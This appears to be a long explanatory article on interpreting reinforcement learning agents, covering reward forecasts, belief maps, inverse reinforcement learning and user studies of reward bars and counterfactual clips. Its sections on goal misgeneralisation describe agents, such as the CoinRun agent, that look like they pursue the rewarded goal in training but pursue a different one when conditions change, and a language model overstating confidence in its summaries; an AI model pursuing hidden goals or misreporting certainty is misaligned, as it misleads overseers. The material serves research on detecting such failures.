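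The printed loss for the grouped version sums the first group's rewards without discounting them, but the definition of the groups does discount them, so anyone implementing this version should check the formula. This discrepancy may partly explain why Towers and colleagues found that using single steps was important for matching the original agent's Q-values.

### Retraining Atari agents

Towers and colleagues used published DQN agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man as teachers for new agents with the larger output, rather than training from scratch. In this procedure, called QDagger, the student first trains for a million steps on the teacher's stored play, then for four million steps while playing the game itself. An extra term in the loss penalises the student for choosing actions with different probabilities from the teacher's, and the weight of this term depends on how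 their average rewards compare. Each run took about seven hours on one graphics processor.

| Game | Original agent's score | Retrained agent's score (N = 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The scores in the table come from one training run per game. Towers and colleagues also varied N from 4 to 25 and w from 1 to 6, with three runs per setting, and no setting reduced final performance much. They had expected larger values of N to require more training but saw no such effect, so they used N = 40, which is outside the range they had compared, for the agents whose forecasts they explained.

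Training was about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274. Part of this slowdown comes from also running the teacher's network, which is unnecessary once training ends.

### Three ways to use the forecast

The simplest use is to plot when the agent expects rewards. Since each single-step prediction has a known discount, Towers and colleagues divide it out and draw the expected rewards as 40 bars. The bars peak every 8 to 9 steps for one moment in Space Invaders, about every 15 steps for Breakout, and about every three for Ms. Pac-Man. These intervals fit the games, since an agent can hit aliens or break bricks only every so often, while pellets lie close together. Peaks further in the future are wider. In the Space Invaders example, the agent expects the first two rewards at steps 6 and 15, but the third is spread over steps 23 and 24, and the fourth over steps 30 to 40.

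A wide peak is ambiguous. Two neighbouring bars of 0.5 could represent a single reward that is certain to arrive on one of those steps, or two separate rewards that each have an even chance of arriving. The average reward at each step is the same in both cases, but the agent collects exactly one reward in the first and zero, one or two in the second.

The bars also leave out the remainder, which can be most of the Q-value. These agents have a discount factor of 0.99, so if rewards arrive at a steady rate, the first 40 steps account for 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, of the total. The plot would then omit about two-thirds of the value the agent uses to choose an action. In games with rare rewards, all 40 bars may be close to zero. Towers acknowledges this problem and doubts that increasing N would solve it, because noise would obscure such small predictions.

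The forecast can also show which parts of the image matter for near and distant rewards. Grad-CAM, a method for making saliency maps, uses gradients to estimate how strongly each part of an image affects a chosen output. Applied to an ordinary Q-value, it gives one map for the whole future. Towers and colleagues instead made a separate map for each time step. In an early Breakout position, the ball mattered most for the reward one step ahead and the bricks mattered more for the reward 40 steps ahead, as a player would expect. Near the end of a game, for reasons Towers and colleagues don't know, the ball was important for the distant reward but not for the near one.

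These maps explain the agent's predictions but may not explain its choices. For example, the bricks could raise the forecast of distant reward equally for every action, in which case they would stand out on the map without affecting what the agent does.

To explain a choice, Towers and colleagues subtract one action's list from another's. For the drone, moving down minus moving up is [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, −2.44], which adds up to the advantage of 0.27. In one moment from the submarine game Seaquest, doing nothing brings a similar reward to firing, but slightly later. After that the two forecasts are the same, so waiting seems only to delay the shot. In a moment from River Raid, moving left instead of right raises the expected reward at one point from 0.2 to 0.8, and then the difference fades.

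Differences tend to fade because the agent returns to its usual policy after the first move, which is also why the lander's predicted crash penalty may hardly vary between actions. The comparison therefore shows how a single departure from the policy affects expected reward, but not what would happen if the agent kept moving right. The 40 bars may also look alike when an action makes the agent lose a life 50 steps later, because that loss affects only the remainder.

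### Can a forecast be a probability?

Towers and colleagues read a bar of 0.8 as an 80% chance of a reward on that step. This is valid if the reward on each step is either zero or a fixed amount c. The expected reward is then c times the probability of a reward, so dividing by c gives the probability. These games meet the condition because they have no negative rewards and DQN training reduces every positive reward to 1.

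When rewards differ in size, the expected reward no longer shows how likely a reward is. Suppose a drone might find either a coin worth 1 point or a chest worth 4 at a given step. An expected reward of 1 could mean that the coin is certain, or that there is a 25% chance of the chest and otherwise nothing. Penalties make the problem worse, because an even chance of +1 or −1 averages to zero, so a plot could be blank at the step where the outcome is decided.

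Reducing all rewards to 1 avoids this problem, but it gives a 10-point pellet and a 200-point ghost in Ms. Pac-Man bars of the same height, so a viewer can see when the agent is likely to score but not how much.

Even where the reading is valid, a bar is only the network's estimate of a probability. One Breakout forecast in Towers's thesis contains a predicted reward of 1.03, which is too high to be a probability. A developer could test the estimates by collecting many steps with a forecast near 0.8 and counting how often a reward arrived. The published comparison checks the retrained agent's totals against the original agent's Q-values, and agreement between them doesn't establish that the separate forecasts are right. Low bars are also hard to interpret. In one Seaquest example, the agent expects a reward around step 5 but spreads it thinly over many steps. Towers and colleagues can't tell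 whether chance in the game causes this or whether more training would sharpen the forecast.

Towers suggests learning a full probability distribution for the reward at each step, as some existing methods do for the total reward. This would distinguish between a coin the agent is certain to get and a chest it is unlikely to get, whatever the reward function.

### The agent that the forecast explains

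The forecasts come from the retrained agent, which Towers proposes using in one of two ways. One is to replace the original agent with it, so that the explanation describes the agent people actually use. The retrained agent adds up the numbers in each action's list and takes the action with the highest total, so the lists show how it chooses, except when it occasionally moves at random.

The retrained agent can also serve as an explainer for the original, which stays in use, but this is riskier because the two may act differently. The students in the table scored 3%, 9% and 13% more than their teachers, which suggests that they sometimes do, though some of the gap could be luck. Even agents with similar scores and Q-values can make different decisions, especially when two options are close in value. If a copy of the drone overestimated the upward path by 0.2 and underestimated the downward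 path by 0.1, its totals would be 3.46 for up and 3.42 for down. It would fly up, and its forecast would explain a trip to the chest that the original never makes. A user should at least confirm that both agents choose the same action before relying on the explanation.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* instead leaves the original agent unchanged and trains a separate network to predict what follows from the agent's policy. The network learns the expected outcome at each future step up to a fixed limit, both for the agent's preferred action and for alternatives. The outcome can be a reward or an event that the user cares about. An event either happens or doesn't, so its average is a probability, which avoids the problem of differing rewards.

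Such a forecast is about the right agent, but it predicts what will happen if the agent follows its policy rather than showing the numbers the agent compared. This matters little for an agent trained with PPO, which doesn't compare Q-values when it acts. But if a DQN agent's Q-values are mistaken, an accurate forecast can differ from them and so hide the mistake that caused the decision.

### Turning 40 numbers into a sentence

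Most people don't know what an expected reward is, so Towers also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, summarise each forecast in a sentence. The program rounds the 40 numbers to two decimal places and inserts them into one of three prompts, which differ in how much knowledge they supply:

- **No knowledge of the game.** The prompt explains that the numbers are predicted rewards and asks for a one-sentence description of the pattern.
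- **Knowledge of the game.** The prompt adds what earns a reward, such as breaking a brick in Breakout, and explains that each number can be read as a probability.
- **Knowledge of the game and the moment.** The model also receives the current screen image.

All three prompts include two invented lists with example answers, because GPT-4o gave the wrong kind of answer without them. They also include an instruction to ignore values close to zero, because the forecasts are noisy there and early summaries described the noise instead of the rewards.

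A typical summary from the first prompt gives the size and timing of a peak, while one from the second describes the same peak as breaking a brick or shooting an alien, which is much easier to understand. Adding the image made little difference, which Towers suspects is because GPT-4o had little training on Atari screens.

Towers considers the summaries effective, but the published examples contain mistakes that matter. For one Space Invaders forecast with a single peak of 0.8, the summary without game knowledge put the reward two steps away, the one with game knowledge put it three steps away, and the one with the image put it on the next step. One possible cause is an example in the prompt. The drone's chest in that example is four steps away, but the sample answer gives five because it counts places in the list from one.

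A more serious mistake was overstating confidence. In one Breakout forecast, the highest bar was 0.27, and the summary written without game knowledge included that number. With game knowledge, the model wrote that the agent would probably break a brick in three steps "with a high level of confidence", even though the prompt had told it to treat the number as a probability. A 27% chance means the agent probably won't break a brick on that step. The game knowledge made the sentence clearer but less accurate, and a reader who sees only the text can't detect the error.

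Newer language models would probably make fewer such mistakes. A simple program could instead find the peaks and fill in a template, with fixed rules for when to write "likely". Towers preferred a language model because it adapts to new games without needing a new template for each. A program could still check the times and probabilities in the model's sentence against the list. In a later test on 100 people, the summaries helped only a little.

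### Forecasting the states an agent will visit

A list of future rewards doesn't show which route the agent expects to take. If two corridors lead to the same chest in the same number of steps, their lists are identical. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) split the Q-value by future state instead. For each state and action, their agent learns a belief map, a table of how often it expects to visit every combination of state and action afterwards, with later visits discounted.

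The agent updates the map H whenever it updates a Q-value:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\, H(s',a^+) - H(s,a)\big]$$

Here α sets the size of the update, and **1**ₛ,ₐ is a table with a 1 for the current situation and action and zeros everywhere else. The rule is the same as the one for Q-values, except that this table replaces the reward. Multiplying each expected visit count by the reward available there and adding up the results gives the Q-value. On the drone's upward path, the chest has an expected discounted visit count of 0.95⁴ = 0.8145 and a reward of 4, so the Q-value is 0.8145 × 4 = 3.26. The map also includes the empty cells on the way, which contribute nothing to the Q-value but show the route.

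Yau and colleagues prove that this match is exact throughout training. The Q-values and the map match at the start because both are zero. Each update mixes old and new values in the same proportions for both, which preserves the match. The proof requires the situation and action to determine the reward. Blackjack breaks this condition because the outcome of a hand depends on the dealer's cards, so Yau and colleagues added separate final states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

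The result records what the agent expected, even where the agent was wrong. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed set of recorded hands. For a hand worth 7 against a dealer's 5, they compared each agent's map for taking another card with simulations of what would actually happen. The second agent greatly overestimated its risk of going bust, which explained why it stopped taking cards too early. A recording would have shown the agent stopping early, but not the mistaken expectation that caused it.

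They call the contents of the map the agent's intention, and cite an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that about 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to intentions. "Intention" is too strong a word, because an agent that expects to go bust doesn't intend to, and the map records bad outcomes in the same way as good ones.

The map also doesn't show the order of future states. In a game where a taxi has to fetch a passenger and drive to a destination, the early maps overlay several routes, including the outward and return journeys. They narrow to a single path only as the taxi gets closer. When Yau and colleagues compared the best action with the second best, the maps showed two equally good routes. In another case, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

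### Can anyone recover the states afterwards?

Yau and colleagues argue that nobody can reconstruct these expectations from a trained agent's Q-values. In their example game, the player first goes up or down, then makes a second choice that earns either 2 points or 1. Both branches offer the 2 points, so both first moves have a Q-value of 2. Someone who knows only that the starting position is worth 2 cannot tell which branch the agent expects to take.

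The argument holds if someone has only the values, but people usually have more. A developer with a copy of the policy and a simulator can run the agent many times and count the states it visits. Yau and colleagues would object that simulations show what the agent will do, while the map shows what it learned to expect, and the blackjack example shows that these can differ. A developer therefore has to record expectations during training to find mistaken ones, but not to learn where the taxi will go.

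### Why state forecasts have stayed small

A belief map needs a number for every situation and action. To apply it to a game of balancing a pole on a cart, Yau and colleagues divided the continuous measurements into 162 combinations of ranges. The DQN agent had two outputs, while the network for its belief maps had 648. The taxi game has 500 situations, but an Atari screen has far too many possible images for such a table, and people couldn't read one that large. The guarantee also doesn't hold for neural networks, because they start with random values instead of zeros. Yau and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits small problems that are easy to draw. They suggest forecasting concepts instead of individual states, such as whether a chess move will lead to a pinned knight.

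Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Based on Q-Value Decomposition by Expected State Transitions*, reduce the number of states by having users group them. For each group, they train an extra critic only on stored steps whose next state belongs to that group. This critic estimates the reward the agent can expect if such a state comes next. It uses the original agent's predictions for everything after that state, so that the explanation stays close to the original Q-value.

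They tested this on a simulated power company that places supply vehicles in three areas before an accident. There are about 125,000 possible patterns of damage but only four types of accident, so four critics were enough. The agent put 15 vehicles in each area. A user might ask why it didn't put 20 in the first area, 15 in the second and 10 in the third. The original Q-values are 1.3614 for the agent's plan and 1.3610 for the user's, and the user can't tell from them why the agent chose its plan. According to the extra critics, the user's plan copes better with accidents in the first area and worse with those that affect the third. This is correct, since each vehicle covers 10 megawatts of damage and accidents in the first area can reach 200 megawatts, which takes 20 vehicles to cover.

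The figures are less reliable for judging how strongly the agent preferred its plan. The four critics' values average 1.4098 for the agent's plan and 1.3890 for the user's, about 50 times the original gap. Each critic's value also applies only if its type of accident happens. The highest value is for accidents in the third area alone, which have a 10% chance, so a user would need to see the probabilities beside the values. Tsuchiya and colleagues suggest showing the probabilities.

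Grouping makes the number of states manageable, but the critics still slow training, which took 107 seconds with all four and 19.5 seconds without them. Each group that a user adds increases the computation. The groups also describe only the next state, so the method can't show that an action will lead somewhere important ten steps later. Tsuchiya and colleagues could apply it repeatedly with assumptions about each step, but that would take even more computation. They haven't tested the explanations on users.

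### Newer forecasts

Later work keeps the forecasts manageable by predicting less. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* combines advantages of both approaches by forecasting which events will happen and when. Someone still has to choose the events, and the published test uses another small taxi world. Saulières describes a narrower forecast that gives only the probability of reaching a goal, which is enough to answer questions such as how likely the agent is to succeed within eight steps.

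Kim and colleagues also divide the expected reward by time, using a system that simulates what follows an action. This requires no special network but depends on a good simulator, which may not exist for a physical robot or a game against people.

Belief maps closely resemble the successor representation, which Peter Dayan published in 1993 to help agents learn. Researchers have adapted it to large problems by replacing states with learned features, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes. A network converts each situation into a list of d numbers, φ(s), and predicts the reward as a weighted sum of them, φ(s) · w. A second network predicts the discounted total of each feature over the future, and the same weights turn those totals into a Q-value. The agent now needs d predictions for each action instead of one for every state, so the method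 can handle images. But people can't interpret a forecast that feature 12 will total 3.4 unless they know what feature 12 represents.

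## Where recordings and value estimates mislead

An unedited recording accurately shows what happened in one run, such as a drone flying down and picking up four coins. But it doesn't establish what the drone was trying to do, or what it would do if something changed. A value estimate shows only what the network predicts. If the network outputs 3.52, the drone may still collect less reward than that.

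### Many goals fit the same clips

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. According to Ng and Russell (2000) in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the key difficulty is that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. This is a problem even for an observer who knows the whole policy, and someone with a few recordings knows much less.

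Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why recorded behaviour doesn't identify an agent's reward function. A reward function that gives every action the same reward fits any recording, because it makes all behaviour optimal. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. The third reason, which matters most for explanations, is that two different goals can call for the same actions in every situation the observer has seen.

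Suppose the drone's coins always lie on the downward path. One reward function gives 1 point per coin. Another gives 1 point for each of the four levels the drone descends and nothing for coins. Both give 4 points for the chest. The rewards are identical at every step of both paths, so the two reward functions produce the same clips, the same Q-values (3.52 and 3.26) and the same forecast for each time step. If the coins are then moved to the upward path, a drone rewarded for coins flies up, where it can get both the coins and the chest, while a drone rewarded for descending still flies down.

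*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves a related result for agents that also earn a bonus for varying their actions. For any state values an observer proposes, some reward function yields both those values and the observed policy. So an observer can't work out the agent's state values just by watching it.

The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that finding the exact reward function is often unnecessary, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome. For example, if the coins never move, it doesn't matter which of the two goals the drone has.

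### The agent that ran past the coin

Developers usually know which reward they trained an agent on, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this isn't enough to tell them what goal the agent will pursue. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

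Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. They trained a PPO agent on levels with varied layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

Clips from these levels would have misled viewers about the agent's goal. In every successful run, the agent dodges enemies, jumps over obstacles and finishes at the coin, so a viewer would naturally conclude that it was trying to get the coin. But when the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. Moving right had earned the agent just as much reward in training as getting the coin, and was probably easier to learn.

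Even clips from the new levels could mislead. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, tested agents on 50,000 levels with moved coins. Its figures imply that a policy that couldn't see the coin would still bump into it in about 55% of levels. The standard agent collected it in about 59%, and the difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone watching three random clips would have about a one in five chance of seeing the agent collect the coin in all of them.

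Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's output for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Then they made the end wall passable. The critic's output peaked just before the wall, but the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. They concluded that the policy had learned to move right, that the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, and that neither had learned the intended goal.

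"Goal" describes what the policy learned better than what the critic learned, because a critic only makes predictions. If the agent has already run past the coin, a high value at the wall is a wrong prediction. But anyone who used that value to explain the agent would wrongly expect it to stop at the wall.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. How much variety an agent needs depends on the game. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the top right corner unless the cheese could appear in quite a large area during training.

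### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Errors in Q-values don't simply average out, because DQN training uses the highest Q-value in the next situation. Suppose two actions are each worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 9 or 11. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 11 in three of the four combinations and 9 in the other. Its average is therefore 10.5.

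van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, give a formula for a similar case. If m actions are equally good, and the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

$$\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

That is 0.33 for two actions, 0.6 for four and 0.89 for 18. Each update carries some of the excess back to the previous situation, where it can become part of the next maximum.

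Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated its future reward in all 49 Atari games they tested. Overestimates don't always affect behaviour. If both of the drone's Q-values were 1 point too high, it would still fly down. In Pong, the agent played optimally despite a slight overestimate. But errors usually differ between actions and situations. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's scores fell as its estimates rose sharply.

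Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the current network to choose the best next action and an older copy of the network to estimate its value. An action that one network overestimates is less likely to get an inflated value from the other, but the two still share many errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, in which van Hasselt and colleagues' agents had scored zero. Nagarajan and colleagues' method, which trains two sets of Q-values on different samples of experience, reduced the overestimate in 42 games. When they used two entirely separate networks, the estimates were often too low, so a reader can't correct for the error by assuming the estimates are always too high.

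Dividing a Q-value by source or time doesn't remove the problem. All the parts are calculated using the next action with the highest total, and an action can have the highest total because the network overrates one or more of its parts.

### Errors about actions the agent rarely takes

Each DQN update uses the result of the action the agent took. If the agent acts randomly one time in ten and has 18 actions, it tries any particular action it doesn't favour about once in 180 steps. When an action hasn't been tried in a given state, the network has to estimate its value by generalising from other experience. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed with simple curves that estimates can fit every sampled point exactly and still be badly wrong between them.

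An agent can act well even if some of its Q-values are wrong. *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (2022) reports that an agent in a small two-step game learned accurate Q-values around its policy when that policy influenced which actions it tried. The network's design may still have prevented it from representing every action's value correctly. Explaining an agent's choices requires more of its Q-values to be accurate. Someone who asks why the agent didn't do something else is asking about an action it rarely takes, so the answer relies on the Q-values learned from the least experience.

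These errors also affect which clips people see. HIGHLIGHTS scores a moment by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. With four equally good actions and the errors described above, the highest estimate is on average 0.6 too high and the lowest 0.6 too low, so the score is about 1.2 when it should be zero. With 18 actions, it is about 1.8. *I Don't Think So* uses the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest, which reduces the average false gap to 0.4 for four actions and 0.1 for 18.

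Choosing the top clips makes the problem worse, for the same reason that taking the highest Q-value does. A program that keeps the five highest-scoring moments out of 10,000 will favour moments with large estimation errors as well as those with high stakes, so a moment when little is at stake can displace a narrow escape.

### Critics that can't rank actions

Developers often judge a critic by its explained variance, the share of the variation in actual returns that its predictions account for. A perfect critic in a game without chance would score 1. Two recent papers suggest that a high score is weak evidence that the critic can tell good actions from bad ones.

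Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, trained PPO agents to trade in a simulated market where the best strategy is known. The critics had an average explained variance of 0.93. The researchers tested them in 120 situations by comparing two trading rates, one slightly above the policy's choice and one slightly below. A PPO critic doesn't estimate the value of actions directly, so they added each action's immediate reward to the critic's value for the next situation. They then compared these estimates with the average outcome of 32 simulations.

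The critics rated the better action higher 51.7% of the time, about the same as chance. Excluding pairs that were too close for the simulations to separate lowered the figure to 49.3%. These agents traded far worse than the known strategy, so more successful agents might have more accurate critics.

*VinePPO* (2024) found the same weakness in language models learning to solve mathematics problems. The critics' explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9. For the largest model, the researchers sampled five possible next steps in a solution and estimated the true value of each from 256 completed attempts. For most of training, the critic picked the best of the five at close to the chance rate of 20%. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suggest this is because early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory, while later steps are more varied.

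A critic can predict returns well and still rank actions wrongly, because returns usually vary far more between situations than between actions in the same situation. Suppose returns in the drone's world typically vary by 10 points and the critic is typically wrong by 0.5. Its explained variance is then 1 − 0.5²/10², or 0.9975. But the two paths at the fork differ by only 0.27, so an error of 0.5 can easily reverse their order.

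Such a critic can still be useful in training, but that doesn't make it a good source of explanations. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) reported that value networks didn't predict true values well but still improved agents' performance by making policy updates less noisy.

### When is a value estimate the agent's reason?

A DQN agent acts on its Q-values, whereas a trained PPO agent would act the same way without its critic. Whether an estimate caused an action doesn't depend on whether the estimate was accurate. If the chest is empty but the DQN drone's Q-value for moving up is 3.60, "It flew up because its network predicted more reward there" is still a faithful explanation, even though the prediction was wrong. But the Q-value is only the immediate cause, and it doesn't show whether the network was responding to the chest or to something that usually appears beside it.

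A PPO agent's critic influences its behavior only during training. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a critic with its own network affects how the agent explores, and so which experience it learns from. But they also found that separate policy and critic networks retain different information. Compared with a shared network, the critic's network held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the policy's held 20% less.

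So a critic's estimate may be a clue to why training produced a certain policy, but calling it the agent's reason for a particular move requires further evidence. An explanation of the CoinRun agent based on its critic wouldn't be faithful, because it would emphasise the wall, and the agent went straight through the wall. (Some systems do consult a value network while choosing, for example to compare moves in a search. In those systems the estimate is again a cause.)

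### Checking predictions against results

The simplest way to check a value estimate is to let the agent play and compare the estimate with the reward it then receives. For every step of each completed episode, Nagarajan and colleagues take the predicted value and subtract the discounted reward the agent received afterward, then average the differences. If the drone's estimate is 4.10 and it collects coins worth 3.52 after discounting, the estimate is 0.58 too high.

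Comparisons of predicted values with observed returns have to use the same discount factor and version of the reward as in training. Episodes that hit a time limit need separate treatment, because the missing rewards make the prediction look too high. Large errors in opposite directions can average out to near zero, so it helps to check different kinds of situation separately.

Recordings cover only the actions that the agent took. To check the value of a rejected action, a developer can return the simulator to the same situation, make the agent take that action, let the policy continue, and average the results of many attempts. Wong and Campajola exposed the chosen and rejected actions to the same random events so that luck wouldn't favour either. With 256 attempts, as in *VinePPO*, the standard error of an estimated success rate is at most about 3 percentage points. This method works for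 few physical robots, because most can't return to exactly the same situation.

### Changing the situation and watching again

To find out which goal an agent has learned, developers need a situation in which the candidate goals call for different actions. Checking the agent's predictions can't settle the question. In another of their mazes, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape, which no clip from training could have shown.

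The same approach can reveal when an agent treats a means as an end. In one game, the agent earned points only by opening chests, and each chest required a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

Each change distinguishes only between the goals that someone thought to compare. Moving the coin ruled out "get the coin", but the agent could still have been heading either for the wall or to the right. The researchers needed the passable wall to tell these apart. Trying several changes should help, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites evidence that combining behaviour from several tasks makes an agent's reward less ambiguous. The agent also has to remain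 competent after the change, because a clip of it stuck at the first obstacle gives little evidence of where it was going.

### Comparing several runs

One run in a changed situation isn't enough either, as the CoinRun agent's many accidental successes show. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with a policy that couldn't see the coin. An agent should do clearly better than that policy before anyone claims it seeks the coin. Over 100 levels, the standard error of a success rate is about 5 percentage points, so a lead of 3.63 points could easily be luck. Over 50,000 levels, the standard error is about 0.2 points and the lead is real, but it still doesn't show that the agent was aiming for the coin.

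More runs of one agent show what that agent tends to do, but another agent trained the same way may behave differently because its network started with different random weights. Langosco and colleagues therefore repeated the training with several random seeds, and the agents consistently pursued the wrong goal.

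## Showing recordings and expected rewards together

Showing clips and value estimates together might make up for the weaknesses of each, since clips leave an agent's goal unclear and value estimates can be wrong about what will happen. For example, the two drones described earlier, one rewarded for coins and the other for descending, behave identically while the coins lie on the downward path. No clip from that world distinguishes them, but reward bars do, because the tallest bar would be labeled "coins" for one drone and "levels descended" for the other. The clip also gives viewers a rough check on the bars. If the coin bar stands at 3.52 and the drone picks up one coin and stops, either the network is wrong or the drone was unlucky, and it's worth watching more runs.

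### Reward bars for selected moments

Yael Septon, Tobias Huber and two colleagues tested reward bars together with HIGHLIGHTS in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). HIGHLIGHTS picked moments with large gaps between Q-values, and the researchers drew reward bars for each one.

One of their two environments was a simulated four-lane highway, where the agent drives a green car among blue ones. Every agent lost 3 points for a crash, but the four agents earned different rewards for their driving style:

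| Agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Being in the right-most lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The other environment was Ms. Pac-Man, with one agent that preferred normal pellets, one that preferred power pellets and one that preferred edible ghosts. Participants compared pairs of reward sources and said which one the agent preferred, or that it had no preference, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

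The researchers recruited 164 people for each environment and kept 127 for the highway and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man after excluding careless or hurried participants. They assigned people at random to four groups, which saw either HIGHLIGHTS moments or randomly sampled ones, with or without bars. Participants saw eight moments per agent on the highway and five in Ms. Pac-Man, where the researchers used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to avoid near-duplicates.

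The groups without reward bars watched a short video of each moment, but the groups with bars saw only a still image. Septon, Huber and colleagues reasoned that bars take time to interpret and that people struggle to read extra information on a video. So nobody in the study saw a clip and bars together. Even the "combined" group, which had well-chosen moments and bars, saw no recording of what happened next.

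### How much did each part contribute?

In both environments, each group with bars did significantly better than each group without them, and the most accurate groups got about 60% of the questions right. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only when there were no bars (p = 0.002). With bars, the choice of moments made no significant difference in either environment.

The Ms. Pac-Man results look as if bars made the careful choice of moments unnecessary. But the researchers didn't test whether HIGHLIGHTS helped less with bars than without, and a significant effect in one comparison and a non-significant one in another don't establish that. For two agents with closely matched priorities, they suggest that HIGHLIGHTS did add something to the bars:

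| Correct answers about the agent | Random moments, video | HIGHLIGHTS, video | Random moments, bars | HIGHLIGHTS, bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Furious | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Pac-Man agent that preferred ghosts | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

This evidence is weak and comes from two of the seven agents. For Fast and Furious, the 95% confidence intervals of the two groups with bars overlap a good deal (34% to 54%, and 41% to 69%). For the ghost-eating agent, no group beat the 33% expected from guessing. That agent's Q-values for ghosts and normal pellets were close, so someone who read the bars correctly might reasonably have answered "both the same", which counted as wrong.

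The task also favoured bars. In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent with the standard weights focused on normal pellets, even though a pellet earned 1 point and a ghost at least 20, because the maze has so many pellets. Since the researchers couldn't tell an agent's priorities from its reward settings, they decided on the right answers by looking at its Q-values and actions over several full games. People with bars therefore saw some of the evidence behind those answers. In the version published in 2023, the researchers acknowledge that the task may have been particularly suited to reward decomposition.

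The Ms. Pac-Man bars cover only the chosen action because many actions are redundant. The bars show where the agent expects most of its reward to come from, but not why it preferred that action to another.

### Playing the chosen and rejected actions together

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, combined bars with moving pictures. Their method, COViz, shows what the agent did and what would have followed from its second choice:

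1. At each step of a simulated run, save the situation and find the action with the second-highest Q-value.
2. Make the agent take that action, then let it follow its policy for a few steps. The studies used seven steps in all.
3. Restore the saved situation and continue the run with the action the agent preferred.
4. Overlay the two futures in one clip. The real car is green, and the alternative is a red rectangle that starts around it and moves away as the paths separate.

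A user can ask for such a clip at any point in the run. To build a summary, COViz ranks the moments by how much the two futures differ in state value at the end of the clip:

$$\text{Im}(s_i) = \left| V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k}) \right|$$

Here sᵢ is the situation where the paths split, k is the number of steps, p marks the real path and q the alternative. Amitai and colleagues first tried choosing moments by the usual gap between Q-values, but on the highway the agent immediately steered back to its original path after those moments, so the two futures looked almost identical.

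Their score also has a flaw, because it ignores any reward the agent collects during the clip. If the drone can earn no more rewards after the coins or the chest, both paths have a state value of zero after seven steps. The fork would then score zero, even though it is the only decision that matters in the drone's world. This is less of a problem on the highway, where an agent can keep earning rewards as long as it avoids a crash.

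The researchers tested COViz on three highway agents with the same rewards as the first three in the table above. Participants saw four moments per agent and compared the agent's priorities two at a time. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, a short early version of the paper, describes the same three kinds of answer as before, so guessing would again be right 33% of the time.

| What participants saw | Correct in study 1 | Correct in study 2 |
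|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary clips | 31% | not tested |
| COViz clips | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz clips and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, the combination did significantly better than either COViz or bars alone (p < 0.001). COViz and bars did not differ significantly in either study. The researchers report a significant advantage over ordinary clips only for the combination.

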